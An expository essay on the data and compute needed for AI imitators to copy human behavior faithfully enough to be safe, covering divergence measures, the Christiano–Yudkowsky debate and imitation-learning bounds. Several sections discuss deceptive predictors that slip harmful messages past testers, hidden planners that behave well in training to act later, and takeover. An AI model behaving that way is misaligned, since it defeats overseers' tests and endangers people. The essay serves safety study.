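# How Much Data and Compute Faithful Imitation of Human Behavior Requires

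## What counts as a faithful imitation of a person

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act from records of someone else acting. Researchers call the system the imitator and the person or people it copies the demonstrator. Most projects aim to teach the imitator a skill, such as driving or transcription, and it doesn't have to perform the skill the way the demonstrator does. Some AI safety researchers instead want a machine that behaves just as a certain person would, because they reason that it should be about as safe as that person. How much recorded behavior and computing this would take is an open question, and people dispute whether it would take more than building a system that only matches human ability.

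Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, gave a concrete version of the idea in 2019. He suggested putting a group of people in a house with a computer, showing them images, videos and audio files, and letting them respond at the keyboard. Their keystrokes are the actions, and whatever reaches them between two actions is an observation. A program learns from a long record of both how the household turns observations into actions. Once its builders are satisfied with the match, they freeze the program and run it. Cohen imagined happy people who earnestly try to follow instructions. Because the copies could run much faster than a human thinks, and in very large numbers, he asked whether enough of them could stop anyone from building a dangerous superhuman AI. He assumed unlimited computation for the sake of argument and acknowledged that a real attempt would need approximations.

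*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) examines six arguments that an advanced imitator would threaten human survival, and rejects all six. Its own argument starts from the fact that no human has ever gained total control over humanity. A machine that did so and then let everyone die would be easy to distinguish from a person, whereas imitation learning trains a system to behave in ways that nobody can distinguish from a person's. The paper contrasts this with reinforcement learning, which trains a system to take whatever actions earn the most reward, regardless of whether they resemble human behavior. The safety argument assumes that the system imitates people well, so it is weaker for less accurate imitators.

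In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger and colleagues grant that imitation has many of the safety benefits of the method they prefer, but they see no reason to expect a pure imitator to surpass the people it learned from. This is why Cohen's plan relies on the speed and number of imitators.

### Policies, cloning and divergence

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) defines a policy as a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given the history of all past actions and observations. The probability of action a after history h is written π(a | h). By this definition, a person has a policy. It is partly random, since someone may act differently when they meet the same situation twice, and the way they act can change as the history grows.

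Each person has their own policy, so "imitating people" is ambiguous. A model of the average person might give a different name each time it was asked, even if the questions were only a minute apart. In the discussion that followed his proposal, Cohen suggested fixing this by labeling each household's data with an identifier. The model then learns from everyone's data, but imitates household 2 when an operator supplies that household's label.

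Behavioral cloning is the standard way to learn a policy from a record. The model receives the history up to some moment and assigns a probability to each possible next action. Training then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the demonstrator's actual action more probable in that context, and repeats this step over the rest of the record. The method is common under other names. Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, pointed out that object recognition systems copy human labelers, translation systems copy translators, and voice transcription systems copy transcribers. He counted reinforcement learning and game-playing programs among the exceptions.

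What behavioral cloning minimizes is cross-entropy, the imitator's average surprise at the demonstrator's actions. The surprise at an action is the negative logarithm of the probability that the imitator gave it. With P for the demonstrator's probabilities and Q for the imitator's, the cross-entropy is

H(P, Q) = −Σ P(a) ln Q(a).

Natural logarithms give the result in nats. Even a perfect imitator has some cross-entropy left, because people are unpredictable. That floor is the entropy of the demonstrator, H(P, P), also called the irreducible loss. The excess above it, the reducible loss, is the KL divergence:

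KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) ln [P(a) / Q(a)].

Suppose a person chooses action A 95% of the time and action B 5% of the time, while an imitator chooses A 90% of the time and B 10%. The person's entropy is 0.199 nats and the imitator's cross-entropy is 0.215 nats, so the KL divergence with the person first is about 0.017 nats per action. With the imitator first, the KL divergence averages over the imitator's actions instead and is 0.021 nats.

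The two directions of the divergence nearly agree here, but they penalize different faults. The human-first version heavily penalizes an imitator for ruling out something the human does, but penalizes it very little for adding something the human never does. The imitator-first version penalizes additions, and the penalty is infinite if the human's probability for the added action is exactly zero. Behavioral cloning minimizes the human-first version, since the record contains only human actions. Additions matter more for safety, so Cohen and colleagues bounded the imitator-first version when they set out to prove that an imitator is safe.

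When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, they already commonly penalize it for its KL divergence from a trusted policy. In practice, that policy is a purely predictive model that imitates human text. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) warns that this constraint can fail when the trusted policy is a Bayesian predictor. Keeping an agent close to a prediction of a person is a weaker guarantee than keeping it close to the person, and the agent inherits the predictor's errors.

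### Three standards of fidelity

Someone who calls an imitation accurate may mean that it does the job as well as the person does, on average. Most claims of human-level performance use this standard, called equal task success, which doesn't measure style or the kinds of mistakes made.

A stricter standard is indistinguishability, meaning that a judge who sees a stretch of behavior cannot tell whether a human or the imitator produced it. The claim must specify the length of the stretch. In the example above, suppose that each choice is independent of the last and that the judge knows both sets of probabilities. The judge gains on average 0.017 nats of evidence per action when watching the human and 0.021 when watching the imitator. Reaching odds of twenty to one takes 3.0 nats, so the judge needs around 180 actions from the human or 145 from the imitator. An imitator that passes for human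 over ten actions may be reliably detected over a thousand. To keep the total divergence below one nat over a million actions, it must average less than a millionth of a nat per action.

The most important standard for Cohen's purpose concerns harm. Events that would be very improbable with the person in charge must stay very improbable with the imitator in charge. An event can be anything from a single keystroke to a whole course of affairs. One odd email from the imitator may change how a client replies, and the reply may put the imitator in a situation its training data never covered, where it is more likely to make another error. This problem, called distribution shift, does the most damage when the environment doesn't reset after an error. Cohen and colleagues compare a driving agent that receives a new car after every crash with one that has only one car.

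Their paper also gives an invented example that shows how much these standards can differ. A travel agent picks restaurants for fussy clients. For each dinner, she decides on four features, including whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star, and she varies her choices because most clients like variety. Some clients, though, demand a star every time and quit the first time they don't get one. To add numbers to this example, suppose that such a client enjoys 95 dinners in 100 whether the agent or her imitator chooses, but that the imitator leaves out the star once in 500 recommendations, which the agent never does. Average task success is identical, but over a thousand recommendations the imitator has about an 86 percent chance of losing the client, while the agent has none. The fault is also hard to detect in training, because it adds only 0.002 nats per recommendation to the divergence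 in the human-first direction. In the imitator-first direction, the divergence is infinite because the agent never leaves out the star.

A judge would probably miss it as well. Someone who reads fifty recommendations has less than a one in ten chance of seeing the fatal one. Passing for human over a short stretch is therefore weak evidence that an imitator will avoid rare disasters, and it becomes weaker as more copies run. If each action has a one in a million chance of being catastrophic, one imitator of an office worker might run for years without a catastrophe. A thousand copies that each take ten thousand actions a day would cause about ten a day.

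Conversely, an imitator whose prose no judge would mistake for a person's might never do anything terrible. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that a system can diverge from human behavior on some inputs, as long as it does not diverge catastrophically in practice. A program that sorts cat pictures can be reliable enough to use without matching human judgment on every picture, and human judges disagree among themselves. If he is right, full indistinguishability requires a good deal of detail that safety does not. But some of that detail supports the reason for trusting a copy, which is that it resembles someone whose conduct we know. Carlsmith concedes that the stranger a system's motives are, the harder it is for people to predict how they will apply in a new case.

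### How safe the original is

An imitation that keeps disasters as rare as they are with people in charge is only as safe as people have been, though nobody in history has taken over the world. Advocates of imitation hope to copy fairly ordinary human traits. Most people have limited ambitions, and they pass up many advantages out of scruple, habit or fatigue. Cohen and Hutter describe human planning as "not laboriously optimized, a bit lazy, pretty high quality". Someone told to organize a conference books a hall and stops there, whereas a planner that cared only about making the conference certain could always find a use for more money and more control over other people.

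That last fact is weaker evidence than it looks, because hardly anyone has had the means. People live among others of roughly equal strength who can resist them, and we mainly know how they behave under that condition. One comment collected on the wiki page *Human safety problem* is that humans are safe only in the sense that they have passed tests on "a very narrow distribution of inputs". Another is that human friendliness is largely a means of cooperating with others of similar power. Commenters on the 2019 proposal made the same objection, that people are mostly harmless in ordinary circumstances but individuals and groups can turn on others once they hold great power. A person might also gain power faster than they develop morally, and a clever enough argument might persuade a decent person to do something monstrous. A perfect copy has all of these weaknesses. Thousands of fast copies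 charged with policing the world would be in a position that few people have been in, or in which people have behaved badly.

In that discussion, Cohen answered by asking what the real household would do if someone called it in at that moment. He doubted that well-adjusted people would bring about everyone's death, however strange their circumstances became, and he expected operators to keep control through rewards and penalties. This is a somewhat persuasive answer about extinction, but less so about ordinary abuses of power, which well-adjusted people have often committed. The household's record also contains no examples of it running the world, so the imitator has to extrapolate, and it may predict the household's behavior wrongly even if the household would have behaved well.

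### What the price consists of

Behavior can be measured in hours or in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. As a rough conversion, a person who types 40 words a minute without a pause produces about 3,200 tokens an hour, or about 6 million in a working year of 2,000 hours. Most real work produces far less text, but recording mouse movements and everything on the screen produces far more data of other kinds.

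Training compute is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Compute and data can partly substitute for each other. Researchers describe this tradeoff with scaling laws, which are formulas fit to past training runs.

Rare events also take a long time to check. To be 95 percent confident that some act has a probability below one in a million per action, a tester must watch about three million actions without seeing it. At one action every ten seconds, that takes more than 8,000 hours, or about four working years. Showing that the human meets the same limit takes equally long.

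Cohen's plan also needs demonstrators who are chosen for their temperament and agree to have nearly everything they do at a computer recorded. The imitator in the 2021 paper keeps querying its demonstrator after it starts work, though less and less often, so the demonstrator must stay available.

Meta tried something similar on a large scale in 2026. In April, *Meta will start tracking employees screens and keystrokes to train AI* (Roytburg, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the company was installing software on its US employees' computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots. Meta wanted to make its models more competent at using computers. They still lacked basic habits such as choosing from dropdown menus, according to an internal announcement quoted in Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026).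 More than 1,800 employees signed a petition against the program. Meta paused it on June 22, after documents showed that private conversations and performance data had been open to the entire staff, according to The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026). Business Standard reported that the program was still suspended in September and that Meta had not said whether it had trained any model on the recordings.

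Before the pause, Meta let employees switch off the tracking for up to 30 minutes at a time while they handled sensitive matters. These gaps don't harm a model that needs to learn how to use dropdown menus, but an imitator meant to be as trustworthy as the person would miss some of the data showing how that person handles other people's secrets.

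## The argument over whether imitation costs more than human-level ability

Much of this dispute began with a plan by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, for building a very capable system out of imitated people. Each imitated person works for one day on a small piece of a large problem and sends messages to the others. A new model learns to imitate the whole group, copies of that model form a bigger group, and the cycle repeats. Eliezer Yudkowsky set out his doubts about the plan in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), and Christiano answered them one at a time.

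Yudkowsky agreed that exact copies of trustworthy people would be worth having. To show why, he described a system trained by reinforcement learning to write programs that solve a Rubik's Cube. A developer can easily check that a program solves the cube, but it is much harder to rule out side effects, such as using the computer's memory to send out mobile phone signals. An exact imitation of an honest programmer would avoid this difficulty, because its programs would have only the properties that the programmer's own programs have. But Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could build such an imitation before building something more dangerous.

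### Why a copy might be harder to build

Yudkowsky argues that "exact imitation is a bigger ask than superior capability". He thinks it is harder to build a program that plays Go so much like the nineteenth-century master Shusaku that no scholar can tell the difference than to build one that beats Shusaku. Similarly, a human is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. The imitator needs all the abilities of the thing it imitates in addition to its own. Yudkowsky concludes that a machine able to pass for human under the strictest questioning would probably be smarter than any human. Developers could therefore build dangerous systems for some time before they could build a faithful imitator, and the imitator would itself be a superhuman system they had no prior reason to trust.

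Christiano agreed that this was true of perfect imitation but said that his plan didn't depend on imitating people perfectly. He hoped to train imperfect imitators that might be much less competent than people, but whose errors would not come from pursuing some harmful aim.

The Go example is convincing for Go because the game has a winner, so a program can improve by playing itself, whereas no new games by Shusaku can be collected. Many other skills have no score to train on. Nobody has a formula for a tactful letter, for example, and the practical way to teach a machine to write one has been to show it many letters written by people. For such tasks, fairly good imitation may be the way to reach human-level ability with the least data and compute, even if perfect imitation would require far more.

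Yudkowsky later applied his argument to language models, which learn by predicting human text one piece at a time. He argued that predicting a writer can require more intelligence than the writer had. For example, a web page may list the product of two large primes, followed by the primes. The author chose the primes and multiplied them, which is easy, but a model reading from left to right must factor the product to predict them. Similarly, a person may spend an hour on a rap verse that the model must predict word by word, with a fixed amount of computation for each word.

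Christiano replied that the difficulty of doing a task perfectly has little bearing on a system that is nowhere near perfect. He imagined a game of rock paper scissors in which each player sees an encrypted copy of the opponent's move in advance. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, but a program needs no special ability to win a third of its games. The difficulty also depends on whether the imitator writes the whole page or continues one that someone else began. If it writes the whole page, it can choose the primes first and multiply them, as the author did, and no reader will notice anything odd. It needs to factor only if it must continue someone else's page. Passing for human may therefore take less ability than predicting humans as well as possible.

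### The size of the target

Wei Dai, a longtime participant in AI safety discussions, argued most directly that imitation takes more resources than human-level ability, in response to Cohen's 2019 proposal. He argued that developers could build far fewer systems that imitate humans accurately enough to be safe than systems with human-level ability. He expected the imitations to need much more compute, more research, or both, along with more specific and more expensive training data. He was less sure that they would cost more to run once trained, though he noted that developers would have fewer designs from which to choose an efficient one.

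He also gave a reason to expect imitation to be wasteful. A system that pursues a goal can model people only in as much detail as the goal requires, while an imitator has to model its demonstrator in full, including habitual errors and chance memories that affect a decision but don't matter to the task. A dangerous AI might need to know little more about human values than that people would oppose its plans, whereas a safe imitator would need to model those values accurately. If so, the dangerous system could be built first.

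Cohen conceded that reinforcement learning needs far less data and intelligence than imitation does for chess, and somewhat less for driving. But he thought the comparison changes for a system capable of taking over the world, which would have to predict how people might detect and resist it under many plans that it never carries out. An imitator only has to predict a few people in the situations it actually meets. Since the task and the usual human approach to it determine most of what a person does at work, he also expected an inaccurate imitator to err mostly on quirks, which are the safest things to get wrong.

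The size of a target alone is a poor guide to how much data and compute it takes to reach, because a small target with frequent feedback can be easier to reach than a large one with little. An imitator trained on recorded behavior gets feedback on every action, while a system trained on a goal such as "run this office well" may get it once a quarter. Wei Dai's point about data seems stronger. A model can learn how people write emails from a million strangers' emails, but those emails contain little about what one particular person would do if offered a bribe.

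### How quickly safety is lost

If perfect imitation is out of reach, the data and compute required depend on how much inaccuracy is tolerable. Yudkowsky said he did not know how fast safety declines as a copy becomes less exact, and he thought it depended on the kind of inexactness. A copy of Christiano known to differ from him only in having an IQ five points lower would still be fairly safe. A copy that merely passed for human would give no protection against anything a human judge can't detect, including the hidden phone signals. A copy that was close to the original only by some simple numerical measure could lose its safety very quickly if an intelligent adversary chose the remaining differences.

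Yudkowsky then estimated how much human data it would take to catch such an adversary. Christiano had once suggested training about a million predictors, diverse enough that at least one would predict people faithfully, and testing them against what real people do. Some of the others might be highly intelligent systems with aims of their own, which would predict honestly almost all the time and occasionally slip in a harmful message. Suppose that the organization of imitated people sends a quadrillion (10¹⁵) messages and that a dishonest predictor could do its damage by corrupting a billion (10⁹) of them. Probabilities must add up to one, so the predictor has to take the probability of its fake messages away from the genuine ones. The share it takes is

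ε = 10⁹ / 10¹⁵ = 10⁻⁶.

Now a real person writes a message. If the honest predictor gave that message probability p, the dishonest one gave it p(1 − ε). The odds in favor of the honest predictor grow by a factor of 1/(1 − ε), which amounts to about a millionth of a nat of evidence. After n samples, the odds are about

e^(nε) to 1.

A million samples give odds of only 2.7 to 1. To reach 1,000 to 1, the testers need ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats, or about 7 million samples.

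Having many bad predictors makes this worse, because some will be lucky. Each can overrate some messages and underrate others, which is like betting on coin flips. Out of a million such predictors, about a thousand can get 1,000 to 1 ahead by chance. The testers need another 6.9 nats to cancel that lead, which brings the total to about 14 million samples.

Each sample is one person thinking for a day. At 250 working days a year, 7 million samples take 28,000 person-years and 14 million take 56,000. Yudkowsky also wanted the demonstrators to be vetted as trustworthy, and he thought even a hundred such people would be a lot to ask for. A hundred people would each have to work for 560 years to produce 14 million samples. He suspected that every bad predictor might require its own 14 million samples. A million bad predictors would then require 56 billion person-years, or seven years of work from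 everyone alive. Since a single sample tests all the predictors at once, this larger figure seems right only if they misbehave at different times.

Christiano's best guess was that testers would need only O(1) samples per bad predictor, a fixed number that doesn't grow with the size of the problem. If that number were one, a million bad predictors would take a million days of work, or 4,000 person-years. He didn't give a method. He called this a tricky mathematical problem but thought it much less worrying than his plan's other problems.

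Whether he is right probably depends on how the corruption is spread across situations. Suppose a dishonest predictor is completely wrong in one situation out of a million and correct in the rest. Testers who can find that situation need to ask a person about it only once or twice. The imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proposed in 2021 exploits this by querying its demonstrator when its leading hypotheses disagree. But if the predictor gives a one in a million chance of a fake message in every situation, all questions are equally revealing, and it is hard to avoid gathering evidence slowly. The disagreements are also hard to find, because no predictor can list its probabilities for every message a person might write.

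The scheme could also require too much compute, since training a million predictors instead of one takes about a million times as much. Yudkowsky wanted a slowdown closer to twentyfold, and Christiano thought even a tenfold slowdown was almost hopeless. By 2018, Christiano had become pessimistic about using large collections of predictors and was more hopeful about methods for inspecting a model's inner workings.

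The estimate is therefore of what one kind of guarantee requires, a guarantee against an opponent that chooses its errors carefully. An imitator that made accidental errors at a rate of one in a million would produce just as many bad messages, but they would mostly be slips and nonsense that didn't add up to a plan. In both cases, the divergence with the human distribution as its first argument is only a millionth of a nat per message, so the average training loss can't distinguish the two kinds of error.

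### When the closest copy is useless

Christiano makes his own objection to exact imitation in *Against mimicry*, using the example of a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person stacks them in about three seconds 95 percent of the time and knocks the pile over the other 5 percent. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does. By several natural measures, the robot imitates the person best by knocking the blocks over every time.

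One of those measures is KL divergence, and the result is clearest with the imitator first. Let q be the fraction of trials in which the robot fails, so that it stacks the blocks slowly in the remaining 1 − q. The person never stacks them slowly, so any value of q below 1 makes the divergence infinite. If the robot always fails, the divergence is

KL(robot‖human) = ln(1 / 0.05) = ln 20 ≈ 3.0 nats.

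With the human first, the divergence is infinite whatever the robot does, because the robot never produces the three-second success that the person usually achieves. This version therefore can't rank the robot's options. If the robot had a tiny, fixed chance of a fast success, the human-first version would favor failure for the remaining trials, just as the robot-first version does, because the record contains failures but no slow successes.

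The robot that always fails is safe in the sense that no event is more than twenty times as likely with the robot as with the person. This limit is reassuring when failure means a fallen pile of blocks, but not when it means a car crash. The user wants the robot to succeed slowly, which the person never demonstrates. Christiano concluded that imitation can't guarantee that a system will never do anything its user wouldn't do, and that users shouldn't even want this guarantee.

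An imitator that lacks some human ability may reproduce the parts of human behavior it can manage, including the mistakes, in the wrong proportions, rather than behave like a slightly clumsy human. Developers may therefore have to reach human-level ability before it makes sense to aim for faithful imitation, which supports Yudkowsky's view that ability comes first.

Christiano saw no easy and principled way to fix this within imitation. He wrote that the most obvious response is to train the system to maximize something, such as a rater's score for how well its actions reproduce the intended behavior, but that this brings back some of the dangers of reinforcement learning. A commenter suggested measuring how far apart the outcomes are, so that a slow success would count as close to a fast one. This would work for blocks, but it is harder to measure how far apart two legal opinions are.

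### Whether a dangerous copy would give itself away

In a November 2025 *AI Magazine* paper, Cohen and Hutter require much less accuracy, because a takeover that ended in extinction would look nothing like human conduct. If developers need only enough accuracy to exclude behavior that extreme, ordinary training might reach it early. Cohen had similarly argued in his exchange with Wei Dai that modeling a person as indifferent to human life would be a gross error, and that small or moderate errors about a person's values would not end the world.

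David Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) describes how a small error in imitating human planning might make a model dangerous. People plan, so a flexible model that learns to imitate their decisions will presumably learn something like their planning, though probably with some mistakes. A person plans over a limited period and at some point has enough of what they want. The model might learn a version of this process that lacks one of those limits, and it could then seek more resources and control for almost any goal. Krueger was quite uncertain how serious this is. He added that the model's approximation of human planning might be good enough, and that developers could restrict the model to designs that don't plan.

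Cohen and Hutter reply that the model has to fit all of its training data, and that human planning is very different from unlimited planning. Even people who spend hours on the wording of a paper don't try to seize the world's resources to make sure it is good. A model that treats people as unlimited planners will therefore keep making wrong predictions, and one that treats them as human in most contexts but as perfect planners in a few special ones would be needlessly complicated. They expect an advanced learning algorithm to correct a wrong model if a small change would make it better.

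This is a good answer to the version in which the limits disappear entirely. An office worker's record is full of moments when the worker stops because the job is done, and each is evidence against a planner that never stops. The answer is weaker where the record contains no evidence. Suppose one model stops because it has enough, and another stops because the worker has no means of gaining more. Both may predict the same keystrokes for years and then differ greatly once they have the means. The amount of data then matters less than whether it includes situations that distinguish the two models. Such data is hard to get because people with great power rarely agree to have their computers recorded.

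A takeover is also easy to recognize only once it has begun. A system that behaves like a person a million times and then does something terrible has an excellent average score until then. Cohen and Hutter's case therefore depends on the imitator containing nothing that is waiting for an opportunity, which two of their other rebuttals address.

Yudkowsky has argued that a system able to simulate human reasoning about means and ends must contain a part that reasons this way, and that this part could discover that controlling people serves its ends. Cohen and Hutter answer that such a part only computes a plan from the goal and the possible actions it is given. It might work out how a person would get computers manufactured by sending emails, but no computers would be made unless something sent those emails.

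The other rebuttal concerns a hidden planner that imitates people during training so that it survives to act later. Cohen and Hutter argue that during training, such a planner could do nothing useful except approve the output of whichever part of the network predicts the human. A fixed "yes" would work just as well, so training should gradually remove the planner. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive and that some network designs complicate it.

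These replies make the hidden adversary seem less likely, but they don't establish how likely it is, and the data and compute that safe imitation requires depend heavily on that probability. Developers need enough data to remove gross errors if no adversary is present, but may need something like Yudkowsky's 14 million days if one is. Christiano distinguished systems that plan because they imitate people who plan from systems that plan in order to imitate well. He judged that the language models he knew were mostly of the first kind, and thought that only evidence could settle when that would change.

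### Copying someone who keeps learning

Cohen's builders freeze their program, but the people it copies would keep learning. Steven Byrnes (2026) argues in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* that a frozen imitator can't reproduce this learning. Learning a subject over months changes a person's brain. The imitator's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, no longer change, so it has to hold everything new in its temporary working memory.

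Byrnes imagines Joe, who spends a month studying category theory. He thinks that language models can imitate Joe well both before and after that month, but can't imitate the learning in between, at least not in a way that would extend to years spent developing a field that is absent from the training data. An ideal predictor with unlimited computation could imitate that learning by considering every possible learning procedure, but a real one would need to run something like Joe's own, which Byrnes doesn't consider imitation learning.

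In an earlier exchange, Byrnes proposed a test that starts by training AlphaZero, a program that learns chess by playing against itself, to a rating of 2500, about grandmaster level, and saving its state at every stage. An ordinary network would then be trained on this history, frozen, and tested on whether it could continue the improvement to 3500, far beyond any human. Byrnes is confident that it would fail. His opponent agreed that present methods would fail, but expected future imitators to succeed if they could play about as many games as AlphaZero does.

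Commenters on the 2026 essay raised the more practical objection that a model can write notes as it works and read them later, so its memory isn't limited to one pass through the network. Byrnes replied that notes help only a reader who can understand them. He proposed to test this by removing all linear algebra from a model's training data and then giving it the textbooks. He predicted that the model couldn't build on them, however many notes it took. One commenter thought further training could teach a model to write explanations suited to itself. Nobody had run the experiment when Byrnes described it.

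Another answer, from his opponent in the earlier exchange, was to let the imitator's weights keep changing and train it, purely by imitation, to learn the way a person learns. This seems possible in principle, but the training data would have to show people learning over long periods. If each of Yudkowsky's 14 million samples lasted a month instead of a day, they would take about 1.2 million person-years to record.

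Builders could also retrain the imitator every few weeks on new recordings of the demonstrator, but this would work only for an imitator that keeps pace with the person. Cohen's plan relies on copies that run much faster than people. A copy running a hundred times faster gets through a year of experience in under four days, so within a week it would need to imitate how a person acts after experiences that no person has yet had.

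### Whether safety requires human likeness

All of this matters less if a system can be safe without resembling a person. Carlsmith addressed that question in a December 2025 talk responding to an argument from the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that current training methods will produce AIs with strange, alien motives, and that superintelligent AIs with such motives will create a world without value. Carlsmith finds the strangeness plausible but does not think odd behavior on some inputs has to end in disaster.

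Carlsmith traces the demand for exactness to a picture of AI as an all-powerful ruler. A ruler who pursues slightly wrong values with unlimited power may well ruin everything, and Carlsmith wouldn't trust a human in that position either. He would rather have developers build systems that follow instructions safely and don't resist correction, and he knows of no comparable argument that such behavior fails unless it is exactly right. He gives the example of two honest people whose ideas of honesty differ slightly. They refuse slightly different sets of lies, and both may be perfectly safe to deal with.

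Carlsmith accepts that intense search could undo this, because a system that looks through a huge number of options for the best one is more likely to find the rare cases where its standards differ from ours. A system that deliberately behaves well under testing would also make the tests unreliable evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Both problems resemble Yudkowsky's adversary, so Carlsmith and Yudkowsky disagree more about how likely an adversary is to appear than about what it could do.

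### What each position predicts

If Yudkowsky and Wei Dai are right, machines should reach human skill in a domain well before they can pass for the people who have that skill, and with less data and compute. The gap should widen as the judge sees more behavior. At some point, further gains in skill should stop improving the resemblance and may reduce it. Researchers can test this in games, because programs can play them far better than people. Wei Dai's position also implies that general data about people will not replace records of the particular person being imitated. It would count against them if, in some domain, imitating human records gave both skill and close resemblance with little data and compute, while reinforcement learning needed more.

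*Against mimicry* suggests that imitators less able than their demonstrators will reproduce human mistakes more often than human successes. Cohen and Hutter's view implies that the largest departures from human behavior disappear early in training, leaving mostly quirks. If so, accident records should show few serious accidents even while an imitator's average score is still modest. Byrnes would expect imitation to be faithful over minutes or days but not over months, and would not expect more recordings of the same kind to help. For Carlsmith, the telling result would be a system that is plainly unlike a person but has a better safety record than people do.

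Yudkowsky's sample estimate is harder to test because it concerns predictors intelligent enough to hide their errors, and imitators that play chess or steer cars are unlikely to be hiding anything. Those imitators can still show how much data it takes to remove accidental errors, which gives a lower bound on the data needed. Removing errors that a predictor hides deliberately could take far more.

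## An imitator with a proven safety bound, and what the bound costs

Because of distribution shift, an imitator's accidental error can also make its later actions worse. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds this effect for plain behavioral cloning. Suppose a task has a fixed number of actions, T, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the imitator picks a different action from the demonstrator's in situations the demonstrator encounters. The imitator's expected total cost is then at most T²ε higher than the demonstrator's.

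The square appears because the imitator has T chances to make its first mistake, and that mistake may spoil up to T actions. With an error rate of one in 1,000 and a task of 100 actions, errors that didn't spread would spoil 0.1 actions on average, but the theorem allows up to 10. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen that comes fairly close to this limit. A program predicts each symbol in a sequence from the one before. In training, its input is the correct previous symbol, but in use its input is its own last output, so its outputs stay wrong after one error until a second error reverses it. At the same error rate, it makes an average of 4.7 mistakes in 100 symbols.

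Their remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The imitator first learns from the demonstrator's own runs. It then acts by itself, and the demonstrator labels each situation it reaches with the action they would have taken. The developers add these labels to the data, retrain the imitator and repeat. The excess cost is now at most uTε plus a constant, where ε is the error rate in the situations that the imitator reaches and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over right afterwards. If u is 5, the limit in the example falls from 10 spoiled actions to about 0.5, plus the constant. If mistakes are irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the advantage disappears.

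Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart racing game, with a human demonstrator and a track floating in space. Plain cloning didn't improve with more data, because the human's laps were nearly all alike and rarely showed how to recover from a mistake. DAgger added one lap of about 1,000 labeled images per round, and after 15 rounds the kart never fell off. Whenever a kart fell during these tests, the game put it back on the track, and the theorem likewise assumes that the task can restart. It also assumes that the demonstrator remains available and that some policy the imitator could learn does well in all the situations that come up.

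### When the length of the task stops mattering

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that plain cloning can do much better than the T² result suggests. To do so, the imitator has to minimize log loss, the cross-entropy that language models already minimize, instead of the number of wrong actions. Counting wrong actions is also a poor way to judge imitation of people, because even a perfect copy of someone who chooses A 95% of the time and B 5% of the time would disagree with them on 9.5% of choices.

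Suppose that the developers have n complete recordings, or trajectories, and a set Π of candidate policies that includes the demonstrator's. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy that training selects satisfies

h² ≤ 2 ln(|Π|/δ) / n.

Here |Π| is the number of candidates and h² is the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is the sum, over all trajectories, of the squared difference between the square roots of the two probabilities. The length of the trajectory does not appear in the bound. The reason is easiest to see with a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation. Until the first disagreement, the imitator and the demonstrator have seen the same things, so the chance that they disagree at some point is the same whichever of them is acting.

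Suppose a job receives a single score between 0 and 1, the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, and there are 2¹⁰⁰ candidate policies. About 60,000 recordings are then enough to bring the expected loss below 1% with 99% confidence, whether the job takes ten actions or ten thousand. Foster and colleagues confirmed this pattern on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, although their demonstrators were trained programs, not people.

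The result assumes that one candidate matches the demonstrator exactly, the recordings are independent runs of the same task, the total score has a limit, and the number of candidates does not grow with the length of the task. The last assumption holds for networks that use the same parameters at every step. When the human acts randomly, the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of recordings, so halving it takes four times as many. If every action earns its own score, the number of recordings needed to keep the total loss below a fixed amount again grows with the square of the task's length.

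This may also explain the kart's results. Its controller was a linear function of pixel colors, which probably could not represent the human's steering however much data it was trained on.

### Three limits on rare events

These results concern average cost, and they put a ceiling on how bad an outcome can be. A catastrophe is better measured by the probability that some event B happens at any point in a trajectory. This probability is P(B) with the human in charge and Q(B) with the imitator in charge. Three measures of fidelity each limit Q(B), some much more tightly than others. The two that use KL divergence rely on the fact that ignoring everything except whether B happened can't increase the divergence.

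Start with the human-first divergence, KL(P‖Q) = D, and an event that the human never causes. The divergence is then at least −ln(1 − Q(B)), which gives

Q(B) ≤ 1 − e^(−D).

An imitator can reach this limit by behaving exactly like the person with probability e^(−D) and causing B otherwise. A total divergence of 0.01 nats therefore permits a 1% chance of disaster, and a divergence of 1 nat permits a 63% chance.

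The imitator-first divergence, KL(Q‖P) = D, gives a different limit. Looking only at whether B happened, the divergence is at least Q(B) ln(1/P(B)) − ln 2, because the entropy of a yes-or-no event is never more than ln 2. Rearranging gives

Q(B) ≤ (D + ln 2) / ln(1/P(B)).

If the divergence is 1 nat and the person would cause B once in a billion trajectories, the imitator's probability of causing B can be as high as 8% by this formula, or 6% by an exact calculation. At 0.01 nats the exact limit is 0.08%, which is still 800,000 times the human rate. However, the imitator will never do anything that has zero probability for the person.

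The strongest guarantee limits the ratio. If no trajectory is more than M times as likely with the imitator as with the person, adding up the trajectories in which B happens gives

Q(B) ≤ M · P(B).

With M = 10, a one-in-a-billion event becomes at most a one-in-100-million event. But the ratios multiply across actions. A ratio of 1.00001 per action grows to about 22,000 over a million actions, and the same event could then happen as often as once in 45,000 trajectories.

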